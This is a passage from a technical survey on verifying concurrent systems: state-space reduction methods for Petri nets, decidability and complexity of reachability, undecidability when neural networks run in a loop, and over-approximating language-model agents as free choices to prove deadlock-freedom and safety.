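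In the lock example, the method doesn't reduce the number of states, because every step that competes with another involves a lock. It can't remove the drafts either, because the model with 1,000 drafts has a million dead markings, and a method that preserves every dead marking has to visit them all.

### Saving memory

The sweep-line method, which Christensen, Kristensen and Mailund published in 2001, visits every marking but doesn't keep them all. It needs a measure of progress, a number that the computer can calculate from a marking and never falls when a transition fires. In the packet protocol, the number of the packet that the receiver expects is such a measure. The computer explores markings in order of progress and deletes those with less progress than any still unexplored, because no later firing can lead back to them. It can still find every dead or forbidden marking, but to show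 the path to an error, it has to store extra information or repeat part of the exploration. A generalized version allows the measure to fall occasionally, but it visits some markings more than once.

If an agent only adds text to its context, the length of the context is a natural measure of progress. The computer would then need to store only contexts of about the same length at any one time. It would still have to generate every context, so this would save memory but not time.

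Hashing reduces the space each marking takes up. Hash compaction replaces each marking with a short fingerprint, for instance 64 bits long. Bit-state hashing uses even less space, setting only one or a few bits per marking in a long row of bits. If a new marking has the same fingerprint as an old one, the search wrongly skips it and may never explore what follows from it. With 32-bit fingerprints, we would expect about 117 pairs among the 1,004,001 markings to share a fingerprint. With 64 bits, the chance of any match is roughly one in 37 million.

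A deadlock found this way is real, but finding none no longer proves that none exist. The ComBack method restores this guarantee by also storing, for each marking, the firing that first produced it. When two fingerprints match, the computer can then reconstruct the stored marking in full and compare it with the new one.

Kristensen and Westergaard write that no single reduction works well on all systems, so a tool has to offer many (tutorial in *Eighth Workshop and Tutorial on Practical Use of Coloured Petri Nets*, ed. Jensen, 2007).

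### Exploring modules separately

Christensen and Petrucci avoid building a single graph for the whole system. They explore each module on its own and record in a synchronization graph how the modules interact. Their modules share transitions. A shared transition fires in all its modules at once, and only if each of them is ready for it. The method works as follows:

1. Explore each module from its initial marking, but fire only its private transitions.
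2. If a module is ready for a shared transition, make a note of this and don't fire it yet.
3. Look for a combination of markings, reachable by private steps, in which every module involved is ready. Fire the shared transition there and add an arc to the synchronization graph.
4. Continue from the new markings until nothing new appears.

Each node in the synchronization graph represents a set of combined markings linked by private steps. In Christensen and Petrucci's first example, one module is ready for the shared transition at the start, while the other has to take a private step first. The computer explores that step only in the module it belongs to.

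Waiting for the other modules also prevents useless work. In an example where processes compete for resources, the resource module has an infinite state space on its own, because nothing limits how many resources come back, but it reaches only nine markings together with the other modules.

In a larger test, two modules communicated through one shared transition. The ordinary state space had 16,384 markings and 126,976 arcs and took 605 seconds to generate. The modules' separate graphs had 256 and 64 markings and took less than three seconds. Christensen and Petrucci calculated that the synchronization graph would have one node and 12,288 arcs, but did not generate it. The three graphs together had 2% of the original nodes and 11% of the arcs.

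This is a favorable case because the two modules hardly restricted each other. Every combination of their markings was reachable, since 256 × 64 = 16,384. In the ordinary state space, 114,688 arcs are private steps of the two modules, and the remaining 12,288 are firings of the shared transition. The synchronization graph also has 12,288 arcs, so the method saved space by compressing the private steps and left the shared ones as they were.

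If all transitions are shared, the synchronization graph is as large as the ordinary state space. This happens in the lock example. Modules of colored nets usually share places, and to apply the method, an analyst has to turn each shared place into its own module. The place Free then becomes a module, and every step either agent takes is a transition shared with it. The method would help only if the agents also did private work between their requests for locks.

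The smaller graphs contain enough information to reconstruct the ordinary state space. Christensen and Petrucci give exact rules for deciding from these graphs whether a marking is reachable or dead and how many tokens a place can hold. For home markings and live transitions, they give only necessary conditions, which can show that a property fails but not that it holds.

Jin, Lakos and Esser also check components separately in *Component-based Design and Analysis*, but they leave data out of the interfaces. An interface automaton describes only the order in which a component receives and sends messages. In their example, an adder receives two numbers and returns the sum. Its automaton has three states, whatever the range of the numbers. The adder itself has 1 + (N + 1) + (N + 1)² states for numbers from 0 to N, which is about a million for N = 1,000. A local check goes through these states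 once to confirm that the adder follows its automaton, and the check of the composed system then uses only the automaton.

Jin and colleagues proved that if the composed automata have no deadlocks and no unexpected messages, neither does the real system. The reverse need not hold. The adder is an ideal case because its numbers never affect the order of its messages. If a component uses its data to choose which component to contact next, the automaton has to allow every choice, and the check may report a deadlock that the real component would avoid.

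### Adding components one at a time

*A Technique to Support Incremental Construction and Verification in Component-Based Software Development* (Nejati, Ng and Abd Ghani, 2025) describes a method for checking a system while developers are still assembling it. The method divides each component into an internal part, which does the computing, and a list of externally visible events. It checks the component for deadlocks, removes its internal steps, connects it to the next component and checks the result. Each round therefore deals with the visible events of the parts already checked and the details of the new one.

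Their tests ran on a computer with 4 GB of memory. For the philosophers, they compared the method with ordinary exploration in CPN Tools and with NuSMV, another program for exhaustive checking:

| Philosophers | Incremental | CPN Tools | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 min, 13 MB | 47 min, 500 MB | 28 min, 60 MB |
| 100 | 33 min, 29 MB | no result | 644 min, 498 MB |
| 500 | 209 min, 64 MB | no result | no result |
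| 1,500 | 514 min, 194 MB | no result | no result |

In a model of cash machines, the incremental method handled 50 machines in 8 minutes and 500 in 206, while the other two programs failed at 50. The third case was a supermarket with cash desks, a store server and stock management. Both incremental and ordinary exploration finished with one line of cash desks, but only the incremental method finished with 5, 10 and 20 lines.

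The comparison is hard to interpret. For 20 lines of cash desks, Nejati and colleagues report about 10²⁰ states, but storing even one bit for each would take 12 million terabytes, so the computer can't have listed them all. Some components also have fewer states with ten lines than with five. A ring of 40 philosophers who pick up one chopstick at a time has about 2 × 10¹⁵ markings by the rule above, far too many for CPN Tools to list in 47 minutes. Either the ordinary model must have had far fewer markings, or its exploration must have been incomplete.

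Removing internal steps is also risky when the property is freedom from deadlock. Suppose an internal step commits a component to accepting either request x or request y, but not both. From outside, both requests seem possible, so a model without that step accepts either one at any time and never gets stuck. The real component blocks a partner that sends the other request. Nejati and colleagues assume that each internal part has fixed behavior, independent of its surroundings. That is reasonable for a cash desk's printer, but a language-model agent's next step depends on everything other agents have sent it.

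### What current tools solve

The Model Checking Contest has compared programs for analyzing Petri nets every year since 2011. Each program usually has up to an hour and 16 GB of memory per task. The models come from industry and research, and most exist in several sizes, called instances. In the state-space task, a program must report four numbers for each instance: the number of markings, the number of arcs, the maximum number of tokens in any one place, and the maximum number of tokens in the whole net.

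*Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest* (Amat, Amparore and colleagues) describes computing the four required numbers about a model's state space as the hardest task in the contest. In 2023, all programs together found 73% of these numbers, compared with 98% of the answers to reachability questions. For six models, no program found any of the four numbers for any instance.

The 2025 Model Checking Contest had 142 models and 1,855 instances, but Kordon, Hulin-Hubard and colleagues did not have time to calculate the shares solved (*Model Checking Contest results for 2025*, 2025). The June 2026 contest had 147 models and 1,953 instances. The best program in the state-space task, tedd, found 5,490 of 7,812 numbers, or 70% (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, 2026). The best program for reachability questions, Tapaal, answered 60,138 of 62,496,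 or 96%.

The gap arises because a program can often answer a single question without computing the whole state space. It can stop when it finds the situation it is looking for, or rule that situation out by calculations on the net's structure. Even in the state-space task, the leading programs use decision diagrams instead of listing markings one by one. These diagrams store large sets of markings compactly by sharing the parts the markings have in common.

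Colored models add another problem because most programs first unfold them, replacing each colored place with one ordinary place per color. Brandt and colleagues give an example with six processes, in which a net with one place and two transitions unfolds into 36 places and 156 transitions. A place that accepts any 16-bit number would become 65,536 places. In the 2023 contest, 34 of the 252 colored instances had no unfolded version because it would have been too large.

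Brandt and colleagues therefore explore colored nets directly. They tested their program on all 272 colored instances from the 2024 contest, with 8,704 reachability questions and a limit of five minutes per question. It answered 7,291 questions (84%), and the leading unfolding program answered 6,697 (77%). Adding two minutes of direct exploration to the unfolding program's usual one-hour procedure raised the number of answers from 7,088 to 7,862.

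These percentages depend on which sizes of each model the organizers include, so they don't predict the result for any particular system of agents. The contest also allows only finite color sets with simple operations, such as comparing two values or moving to the next one, so a guard that runs a neural network would not qualify.

### Loosely coupled agents and neural decisions

Reductions work best for agents that do long stretches of private work and exchange few messages of fixed types. Partial-order reduction and modular exploration then avoid most of the combinations of private steps. Symmetry helps if several agents are copies of one another, and the sweep-line method helps if the agents' records only grow. These reductions all assume that the text the agents produce doesn't affect which step comes next, or affects it only through a simple test whose result the model can store in place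 of the text.

Suppose instead that a neural network reads an agent's draft and decides whether the agent requests the second lock or releases the first. Only two actions are possible, so the drafts fall into two groups and a small, exact state space exists. Building it requires knowing which group each draft belongs to. A computer can find this out for 65,536 drafts by running the network on each one, but it can't run the network on all 2⁸¹⁹² possible values of the hidden vector of 256 numbers.

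The groups of equivalent drafts get smaller if an agent keeps its draft and reads it again later, because two drafts are then equivalent only if the network chooses the same action now and after every later sequence of messages. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can divide the drafts into more than a million groups.

The reductions don't solve this problem, because each needs a justification, known in advance, for merging or skipping markings. Symmetry reduction can't treat two drafts as interchangeable if the network reacts to them differently. Partial-order reduction avoids exploring redundant orders of the same steps, but different drafts lead to different steps. Modular exploration keeps most of an agent's data in that agent's own graph, but that graph is itself too large to list. Sweep-line and hashing don't reduce the number of markings that must be generated. A checker therefore has to process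 whole sets of drafts at once, or replace the network with a simpler model that may allow actions the network would never choose.

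## What can and cannot be decided: unbounded data and neural networks in a loop

Listing 10³⁰ markings is possible in principle but not in practice. If a model has infinitely many reachable markings, listing them all is impossible even in principle, so an analyst needs an algorithm that can answer questions about the model without a full list. A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer for every net. The central question, called reachability, is whether a given net can get from its initial marking to a given marking M. Whether reachability is decidable depends on what the tokens carry and what the guards can test.

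### When the list of markings ends

For ordinary nets, whose tokens carry no data, a computer can determine beforehand whether exploration will stop. Karp and Miller discovered this, according to *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (Esparza and Nielsen, 2024), a survey of results from the 1970s to the 1990s. Their method searches for a sequence of firings that leads from a reachable marking to the same marking plus extra tokens. Extra tokens never prevent a firing in an ordinary net, so the net can repeat the sequence forever, adding tokens each time. Without its Limit place, the packet protocol does this.

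Every ordinary net with infinitely many reachable markings has such a sequence. It must have an infinite run that never repeats a marking. In any run of this kind, some later marking has at least as many tokens in every place as an earlier one, and more in at least one place.

The search can take a lot of memory. Rackoff showed that about 2^(cn log n) units of memory are enough for a net of size n, where c is a constant, and Lipton proved that no algorithm can do with less than about 2^(c√n). The problems are easier if no place ever holds more than one token, since a marking is then a row of yes-or-no values. Reachability and freedom from deadlock are PSPACE-complete for these nets, which means they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Solving them may still take exponential time.

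### Ordinary nets with unlimited tokens

Reachability remains decidable even when an ordinary net has infinitely many markings. A marking of such a net is a list of numbers, one for each place. A transition adds a fixed list to it, such as (−1, +1, 0), unless that would make a number negative. Nets described this way are called vector addition systems. Researchers posed the reachability problem for them in the late 1960s. Ernst Mayr published the first complete proof of decidability in *An Algorithm for the General Petri Net Reachability Problem* (1981), and Kosaraju and Lambert later simplified the proof.

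A newer proof by Jérôme Leroux leads to an algorithm that is much easier to describe. Bizière, Leroux and Sutre (2026), in *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems*, summarize it as two searches that run in parallel:

- One search tries longer and longer firing sequences and stops if it reaches M.
- The other looks for an inductive invariant that excludes M. This is a set of markings that contains the initial marking and that no firing can leave. In the lock example, the markings in which r1 is in exactly one place (free, with A or with B) form such a set, which proves that A and B never hold r1 together.

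The second search covers only sets defined by formulas about adding and comparing whole numbers, so a computer can check each one. Leroux proved that if M is unreachable, one of these sets is a suitable invariant, so one of the two searches must succeed. Bizière and colleagues have extended the use of invariants to branching systems, in which a run is a tree and the contents of several branches can be added together.

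Deadlock is decidable for the same reason. In a dead marking, every transition has at least one empty input place. There are finitely many ways to choose one input place for each transition, and for each choice an algorithm can check whether the net can reach a marking in which all the chosen places are empty. Hack proved that this problem is equivalent to reachability.

Some questions about ordinary nets are undecidable, however. A run is fair if every transition that is enabled infinitely often also fires infinitely often. Carstensen proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a net has an infinite fair run. So if an analyst has to assume fair scheduling to show that a system finishes its work, unlimited tokens alone can make the question undecidable. The question is decidable for nets with finitely many markings.

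### The cost of an exact answer

Lipton proved in 1976 that reachability requires at least exponential memory, and nobody improved that lower bound for about 40 years. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (2018) showed that no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)), is an upper bound on the memory required. Leroux and Schmitz proved an upper bound in 2019. Two papers from 2021 proved a matching lower bound: *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* by Czerwiński and Orlikowski, and *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* by Leroux.

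The Ackermann function is built from a sequence of functions, each made by repeating the one before it. Repeated doubling gives the exponential function 2ⁿ, repeated exponentiation gives a tower of n twos, and repeating the tower operation gives something far larger. The Ackermann function uses the next function in the sequence each time n increases by one, so it eventually outgrows every function in the sequence.

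The problem gets harder as the number of counters (places with no token limit) grows. Kamiński and Lasota (2025) report in *Reachability in Symmetric VASS* that with d counters and a finite list of control states, the problem lies no higher than rung d. With eight counters, it is already at least as hard as the tower rung. The problem is far easier for small systems. *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) gives its exact complexity for five counters without control states.

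These bounds describe the worst nets of each size, and an ordinary model may be much easier to analyze. But they rule out a tool that is efficient on every net.

### Coverability and data that can only be compared

Many safety checks don't require deciding reachability, only the weaker problem of coverability. A marking is coverable if the net can reach a marking that contains at least the same tokens. Checking whether two agents can edit the same file at once is a coverability problem, but checking whether the net can reach a marking where no transition can fire is not, because that depends on which tokens are missing.

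Coverability is easier because extra tokens never disable a transition. If a net can reach the error from one marking, it can also reach it from every larger marking. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the error and keep only the smallest markings that lead to it. There are finitely many of these, although they represent an infinite set.

The same idea works for some nets whose tokens carry values from an infinite set. Coverability is decidable if transitions can only test whether two values are equal, as they might with agent names or session numbers. It is also decidable if transitions can test which of two values is larger, as they might with timestamps.

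Exact reachability is harder. With ordered data it is undecidable, and with equality tests alone its status was still unknown according to *Equivariant ideals of polynomials* (2024). Kamiński and Lasota call it a "hard open problem", and Bizière and colleagues still listed it as open in July 2026. Several special cases are known to be decidable:

- *Bi-reachability in Petri nets with data* (2024) gives an algorithm that decides whether each of two markings is reachable from the other in nets with equality tests.
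- *Equivariant ideals of polynomials* covers reversible nets, where another firing can undo every firing. The result applies to equality tests and to ordered data.
- Kamiński and Lasota cover nets in which values can be renamed separately in each place without changing what the transitions do. Such nets can't match a name in one place with the same name in another.

Kamiński and Lasota also show that reachability in a net with n places (at least two) and d possible data values can be as hard as in a system with (n − 1) × d ordinary counters. The worst-case difficulty therefore grows with the number of data values, even when that number is finite.

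An analyst therefore does not always have to limit the number of agents. Even if a supervisor keeps starting new ones, an algorithm can determine whether two agents can ever hold the same lock, provided that the model only compares the agents' names and never calculates with the data.

### Two counters in one token

Calculation is what makes a full colored net undecidable, and very little of it is enough. The standard way to prove this uses a two-counter machine, a primitive computer with a numbered program and two counters, c₀ and c₁, that hold whole numbers from zero upward. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, use a version with four instructions:

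- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and goes to the next line.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already zero, and goes to the next line.
- JZ(i, ℓ′) jumps to line ℓ′ if counter i is zero and otherwise goes to the next line.
- STOP ends the run and stands on the last line.

The machine starts on line 0 with both counters at zero. Its complete state consists of three numbers, (line, c₀, c₁).

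A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, though slowly. One counter can store several numbers at once, for instance a, b and c as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ, while the other serves as scratch space for multiplying and dividing. Minsky proved that no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it ever stops.

A colored net can simulate the machine with one place and one token. The token's color is the triple (line, c₀, c₁), initially (0, 0, 0). Each INC or DEC instruction becomes a transition. For INC(0) on line 5, the guard checks that the line number is 5, and the outgoing arc returns the token as (6, c₀ + 1, c₁). JZ becomes two transitions, one guarded by cᵢ = 0 and the other by cᵢ > 0, and STOP needs no transition.

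Each step of the machine is now one firing of the net. The net has a dead marking if and only if the machine stops, so an algorithm that could find deadlocks in all colored nets could also decide whether any given two-counter machine stops, which no algorithm can do. By the same argument, no algorithm can decide for all such nets whether the token can ever carry a certain line number.

Limiting the number of tokens made the packet protocol finite, but it doesn't help here because the net never has more than one token. The state space is infinite because the token can carry infinitely many different values. An ordinary net can also store two counters, as the numbers of tokens in two places, but its transitions can't test whether a place is empty. An inhibitor arc adds this test by letting a transition fire only if a certain place is empty. Esparza and Nielsen report that adding the test restores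 the full power of the machine, and that reachability is decidable with one inhibitor arc but undecidable with two.

| What the net contains | Reachability | Coverability |
|---|---|---|
| Finite color sets and a limited number of tokens | Decidable by listing | Decidable by listing |
| Unlimited tokens without data | Decidable, at Ackermann cost | Decidable |
| Infinitely many values, equality tests only | Open | Decidable |
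| Infinitely many values, order tests | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Integers with +1, −1 and a test for zero | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Undecidability is a statement about all nets of a kind, and it leaves room for proofs about particular ones. Consider a program with three lines:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | INC(0) |
| 1 | JZ(1, 0) |
| 2 | STOP |

The machine adds 1 to c₀, tests c₁, which is zero, jumps back to line 0 and repeats forever. A computer that lists the markings of the corresponding net would also run forever. But a person can see that the set "the line is 0 or 1, and c₁ is zero" contains the initial marking and that no firing leaves it, so the machine never stops. No method can find such a proof, or a stopping run, for every program.

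### A neural network that reads its own output

Verifying a colored net can be undecidable even without a neural network, because the net can use any arc expression. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that a common type of neural network is also enough by itself to cause undecidability if its output becomes its next input.

The control system consists of a neural network N, which acts as the controller, and the plant P that it controls. When the plant is in state x, the network computes a control signal u = N(x), and the plant moves to the new state P(x, u). The question is whether the system can get from a set of initial states to a set of bad states.

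The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. The network in the proof takes the line number p and the counters c₀ and c₁ as inputs and outputs their values one step later. The plant passes these outputs back unchanged, so P(x, u) = u.

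The network contains a small group of neurons, or gadget, for each instruction of the machine except STOP. All gadgets run at the same time, but only the one for the current line should change anything. An extra gadget for each line ℓ therefore tests whether p equals ℓ. The following formula does this for whole numbers:

a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p))

If p = ℓ, both inner terms are zero and a is 1. Otherwise one of the inner terms is at least 1, and a is 0. The instructions can then use a as a switch. Formulas that do the work of the gadgets for counter 0 are:

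| Instruction on line ℓ | New line number | New value of c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | p + a | c₀ + a |
| DEC(0) | p + a | ReLU(c₀ − a) |
| JZ(0, ℓ′) | p + a + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1) × ReLU(a − c₀) | c₀ |

If a is 0, each formula returns the old values. If a is 1, INC adds 1 to the counter and DEC subtracts 1, with ReLU keeping the counter from falling below 0. In the formula for JZ, ReLU(a − c₀) is 1 only if a is 1 and the counter is 0. The new line number is then ℓ + 1 + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1) = ℓ′. Otherwise the last term is 0. The gadgets for counter 1 work the same way.

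A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets. On every line except STOP, one gadget computes the new state and the other k − 2 return the old one. The last layer adds up the results and subtracts the old state k − 2 times, which leaves the new state. On the STOP line, all k − 1 gadgets return the old state, so the machine's state does not change.

In the three-line program above, the state after the first step is (1, 1, 0). The gadget for line 0 is switched off and returns (1, 1, 0). Since c₁ = 0, the gadget for line 1 computes the new line number as 1 + 1 + (0 − 1 − 1) × 1 = 0 and returns (0, 1, 0). The sum is (1, 2, 0). Subtracting the old state once gives (0, 1, 0), the correct next state.

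Since the system reaches the last line exactly when the machine stops, no algorithm can decide reachability for all such systems. The problem remains undecidable even with a single initial state and a network that has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Schilling and Zimmermann also fit the construction into a single hidden layer by placing the old layers side by side and passing data from one to the next over seven rounds. This version needs more inputs and outputs as the program gets longer.

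Similar results already existed for recurrent networks. Siegelmann and Sontag proved one in 1991, and Hyötyniemi encoded a two-counter machine in a ReLU network in 1996. Schilling and Zimmermann say their own construction is mainly of pedagogical value. It is particularly useful for thinking about agents because its network follows a memoryless policy, while three numbers are stored in its surroundings. An agent that retains nothing between calls can get the same kind of memory by writing notes to a file and reading them back.

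*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) points out an error in an earlier proof of this kind for memoryless agents. That proof builds a discontinuous function from ReLU neurons, which can only produce continuous ones. The line test above is continuous. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 around ℓ, and its values between whole numbers don't matter because the system only produces whole numbers.

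The difficulty comes from running the network in a loop. For a single pass through a ReLU network, with linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, reachability is decidable. It is also NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may take very long to find one.

Networks that use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU are harder to analyze even for one pass, because the sigmoid involves exponentials. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proves that one-pass reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the numbers involved. For deeper networks, the proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials in number theory.

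### Finding a bad state and proving there is none

A search can still find errors in systems for which reachability is undecidable. If there is one initial state, a computer can run the loop and check after each step whether the state is bad. It will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable, but may run forever if none is. A problem is called semi-decidable if, as here, an algorithm always confirms a "yes" but may never stop when the answer is "no".

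A program can't try infinitely many initial states one by one, but a ReLU network turns a region with flat sides into finitely many regions with flat sides, so the program can calculate all states after one step, then after two, and so on. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that whether the system can reach a bad state is semi-decidable for a broader class of plants, including those that switch between several linear rules, such as models of adaptive cruise control. They represent real numbers as infinite strings of digits and describe the network, the plant and the bad states by automata that read these strings. For each number of steps k, they combine the automata into one that accepts exactly the runs of k steps that end in a bad state, and a computer can test whether this automaton accepts anything.

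Semi-decidability is useful for finding bugs but not enough for certification, because a search that is still running, like a partial state space, can't rule out a bad state.

Ordinary Petri nets avoid this problem because a second search, for an invariant, succeeds whenever there is no bad state for the first search to find. No second search can always do this for neural networks in a loop. If every safe system had a safety proof in some format that a computer could check, a program could try all possible proofs while also searching for a bad state, and one of the two searches would always finish. That would make the problem decidable, but it is undecidable. So whatever proof format a verifier uses, some safe networks have no proof in that format.

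### Several agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues ask what is decidable for several neural agents in a shared environment. Each agent has a hidden state and observes part of the environment. At each step, the actions of all the agents determine which states the environment can move to next. They assume that linear inequalities, combined with "and" and "or", can describe the networks, the environment and the initial states. ReLU networks satisfy this condition exactly. Piecewise-linear functions can approximate other functions, but then the result applies to the approximation.

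They write requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. Its basic statements here are inequalities about the environment, such as "the distance between two robots is at least 1". Operators turn these into statements about the next step, all future steps ("always") or some future step ("eventually"). A requirement is bounded if it concerns only a fixed number of steps.

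Bounded requirements are decidable. The proof expresses each step as linear inequalities, with yes-or-no variables to record which side of zero each ReLU's input is on. If one step needs m variables of a certain kind, a run of t steps needs at most (t + 1) × m. The result is a standard type of finite problem that existing solvers can always settle, given enough time. This works for any number of agents and for hidden states with infinitely many possible values, because the solver works with inequalities instead of listing states.

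Unbounded requirements are undecidable in general, even with a single agent. In the proof, the agent sees the entire environment, and its action becomes the environment's next state. Recurrent networks can simulate any computer, and an earlier theorem about them implies that no algorithm can always decide whether the first number in the agent's output will eventually exceed a given threshold.

"The agents don't collide within 50 steps" is therefore decidable for this class of systems, but "the agents never collide" is not. The bounded version is enough if the program around the agents ends every task after 50 steps and resets them completely, because a proof for 50 steps then covers everything they can do. If files or hidden states persist after the reset, the proof must also cover every state in which the next task can start. For unbounded requirements, Hosseini and colleagues use methods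 that sometimes succeed and otherwise return "unknown".

### The objection that real computers are finite

All the undecidability proofs above need numbers that can grow without limit. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or fewer, so they have finitely many hidden states. If a network's environment is also finite, listing all reachable states must end, which makes verification decidable in principle.

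Even a finite list of states can be too long to use. A hidden state of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10⁴⁹³². A computer that had listed 10¹⁸ states per second since the Big Bang would have listed fewer than 10³⁶ by now. A language-model agent whose context contains 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, and two such agents have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

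Finite precision also changes what the network does. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. The network that simulates a two-counter machine would therefore stop counting at 2,048, and a program that should halt once a counter reaches 3,000 would run forever. An analysis that assumes exact real numbers might find a bad state that the actual network never reaches, or miss one that appears only through rounding. To certify the deployed system, an analyst has to model the rounding or prove that it can't affect the result.

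For networks with limited precision (quantized networks), a standard argument shows that the problem is in PSPACE. Suppose that n bits describe the complete state of a network and its surroundings, and that computing one step is fast. A shortest path to a bad state visits no state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A program can look for a path of at most 2ⁿ steps from A to B by trying every possible midpoint C and searching in the same way for paths of half the length from A to C and from C to B. It stores only one midpoint for each level of halving, so it needs about n² bits of memory, which is polynomial in n. For the hidden state of 16,384 bits, the stored midpoints would fit into 34 megabytes, but the search would take even longer than listing every state.

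Checking a loop that contains a quantized network is also one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. If x and y are bits, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND, and 1 − x computes NOT. A network can build every logic circuit from these two operations, using numbers of only a few bits. If its output is fed back as input, it can simulate any computer with limited memory. Checking the loop is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as checking an ordinary Petri net with at most one token per place.

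Language models are transformers, networks that compute the next text token from all the tokens in their context. With fixed precision and a limited context, the same PSPACE upper bound applies to an agent built on one. The problem is easier if the agent only adds text and stops when its context is full. It is then in NP, because a run has at most as many steps as the context has room for tokens, and anyone given the text of a bad run can check it quickly. There may still be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. If the surrounding program summarizes or deletes old text to make room, the agent can continue for exponentially many steps, and only the PSPACE bound remains.

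Random sampling can make a language model's weights irrelevant to whether a bad state is reachable. Softmax, the usual formula for turning the model's scores into probabilities, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. If we take the formula literally, the model can output any text, so an exhaustive check would give the same result for any weights. The result would depend only on what the surrounding program does with the text. The weights do matter if the system always picks the most likely token or excludes unlikely ones.

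### Memory outside the network

The bound disappears again if an agent can use external memory that grows without limit. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite table of rules and an endless tape. At each step it reads one symbol, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one position. The table is finite, so a quantized network can store it, and a file of unlimited length can serve as the tape. The agent needs two tools, one to read the file at the current position and one to write there and move one position. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for all such agents whether they ever reach a bad state, however few bits their weights have.

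Actual disks are finite, so the objection about real computers applies here as well. But a one-terabyte disk has about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possible contents, which is too many to check exhaustively in practice.

Decidability depends more on how the agent can use its memory than on the memory's size. *PVASS Reachability is Decidable* (2025) covers vector addition systems with an unlimited stack, a memory from which a program can read only the item it added last, as in nested function calls. A second stack would again make the system as powerful as a Turing machine, because the two stacks could hold the parts of the tape to the left and right of the current position. An analyst can leave an endless log out of the model if agents write to it but never read it, just like the drafts that no guard reads.

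## Replacing a neural agent with a simpler model

The usual way to keep a state space finite is to leave the neural network out of the model. The analyst lists the outputs that matter to the rest of the system and lets a simplified agent produce any of them at any time. This replacement usually adds behavior that the real agent doesn't have, whereas the exact reductions preserve the answer to the question being checked. The analyst can still use the simplified model to prove that something never happens, but the added behavior can hide a deadlock.

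### The network as a free choice

Suppose a reviewer agent reads a document and replies in free text, and the surrounding program checks the reply only for the word "approve" or "reject". The net represents the reviewer as a transition with a free variable whose value is either approve or reject. Its tokens don't carry the prompt, context or hidden vectors. Whenever the reviewer has to reply, the checker tries both values. The real reviewer might always approve the third version of a document, but the model also includes runs in which it rejects the third version and many later ones.

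A result about this model applies to the real system only if every real output corresponds to one the model lists. A reply such as "Approve, once someone fixes the budget" contains one of the two expected words, but the program may misinterpret it. Other replies contain both words or neither. The model must allow whatever the surrounding program does in each of these cases. The simplest solution is a parser that turns every unexpected reply into a third value, "invalid", which the model also lists.

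The net needs a separate outcome for no reply, because a call to a language model may never return. Delay matters even when the reply is normal. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a travel-booking system in which an agent reads the date June 14 and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to June 21, but the agent still books June 14. A net that combines reading, deciding and booking in a single transition firing can't represent this sequence. It has to split the call into a start and a finish so that other agents can act in between, as Khan's model does with separate phases for reading, generating and writing.

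Khan's proofs also assume that each call is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. Khan acknowledges this as a limitation of the results. Modeling the agent as a free choice doesn't require this assumption, because the checker tries every listed output.

Finally, the net must include every channel through which the agents can affect each other. If the reviewer can edit a shared file that the net leaves out, another agent may read that file and act in a way that appears in no run of the net.

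Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, apply the same idea to language-model agents. Their workflows treat every call to a model, a tool or a human as an opaque function with fixed input and output types. A translation turns the workflow into one program per agent and adds messages that tell the other agents which branch the deciding agent has taken. Bollig and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that the resulting programs can't deadlock, whatever values the calls return, as long as every call does return. They leave calls that never return to future work. Actions that a workflow declares as effects may also change things outside it.

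The guarantee covers coordination, not the quality of the work. In a small test where language models had to write such workflows for arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten cases. All ten ran to the end, but four returned the wrong number.

### Why safety carries over

An over-approximation allows every behavior of the original and possibly more. To make this precise, let α be a function that turns each state of the real system into a marking of the model, for instance by deleting the agents' contexts. The model is an over-approximation if it meets two conditions:

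1. α turns the real initial state into the model's initial marking.
2. If the real system can go from state s to state s′ in one step, the model can go from α(s) to α(s′), or the two markings are the same.

To check a safety property, the analyst also needs a third condition, which is that α turns every bad state into a bad marking.

Suppose the real system can reach a bad state through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. By condition 1, α(s₀) is the initial marking. By condition 2, the model can follow the real system step by step from α(s₀) to α(sₙ), so α(sₙ) is reachable. By condition 3, α(sₙ) is bad. Therefore, if a complete exploration of the model finds no bad marking, the real system can't reach a bad state.

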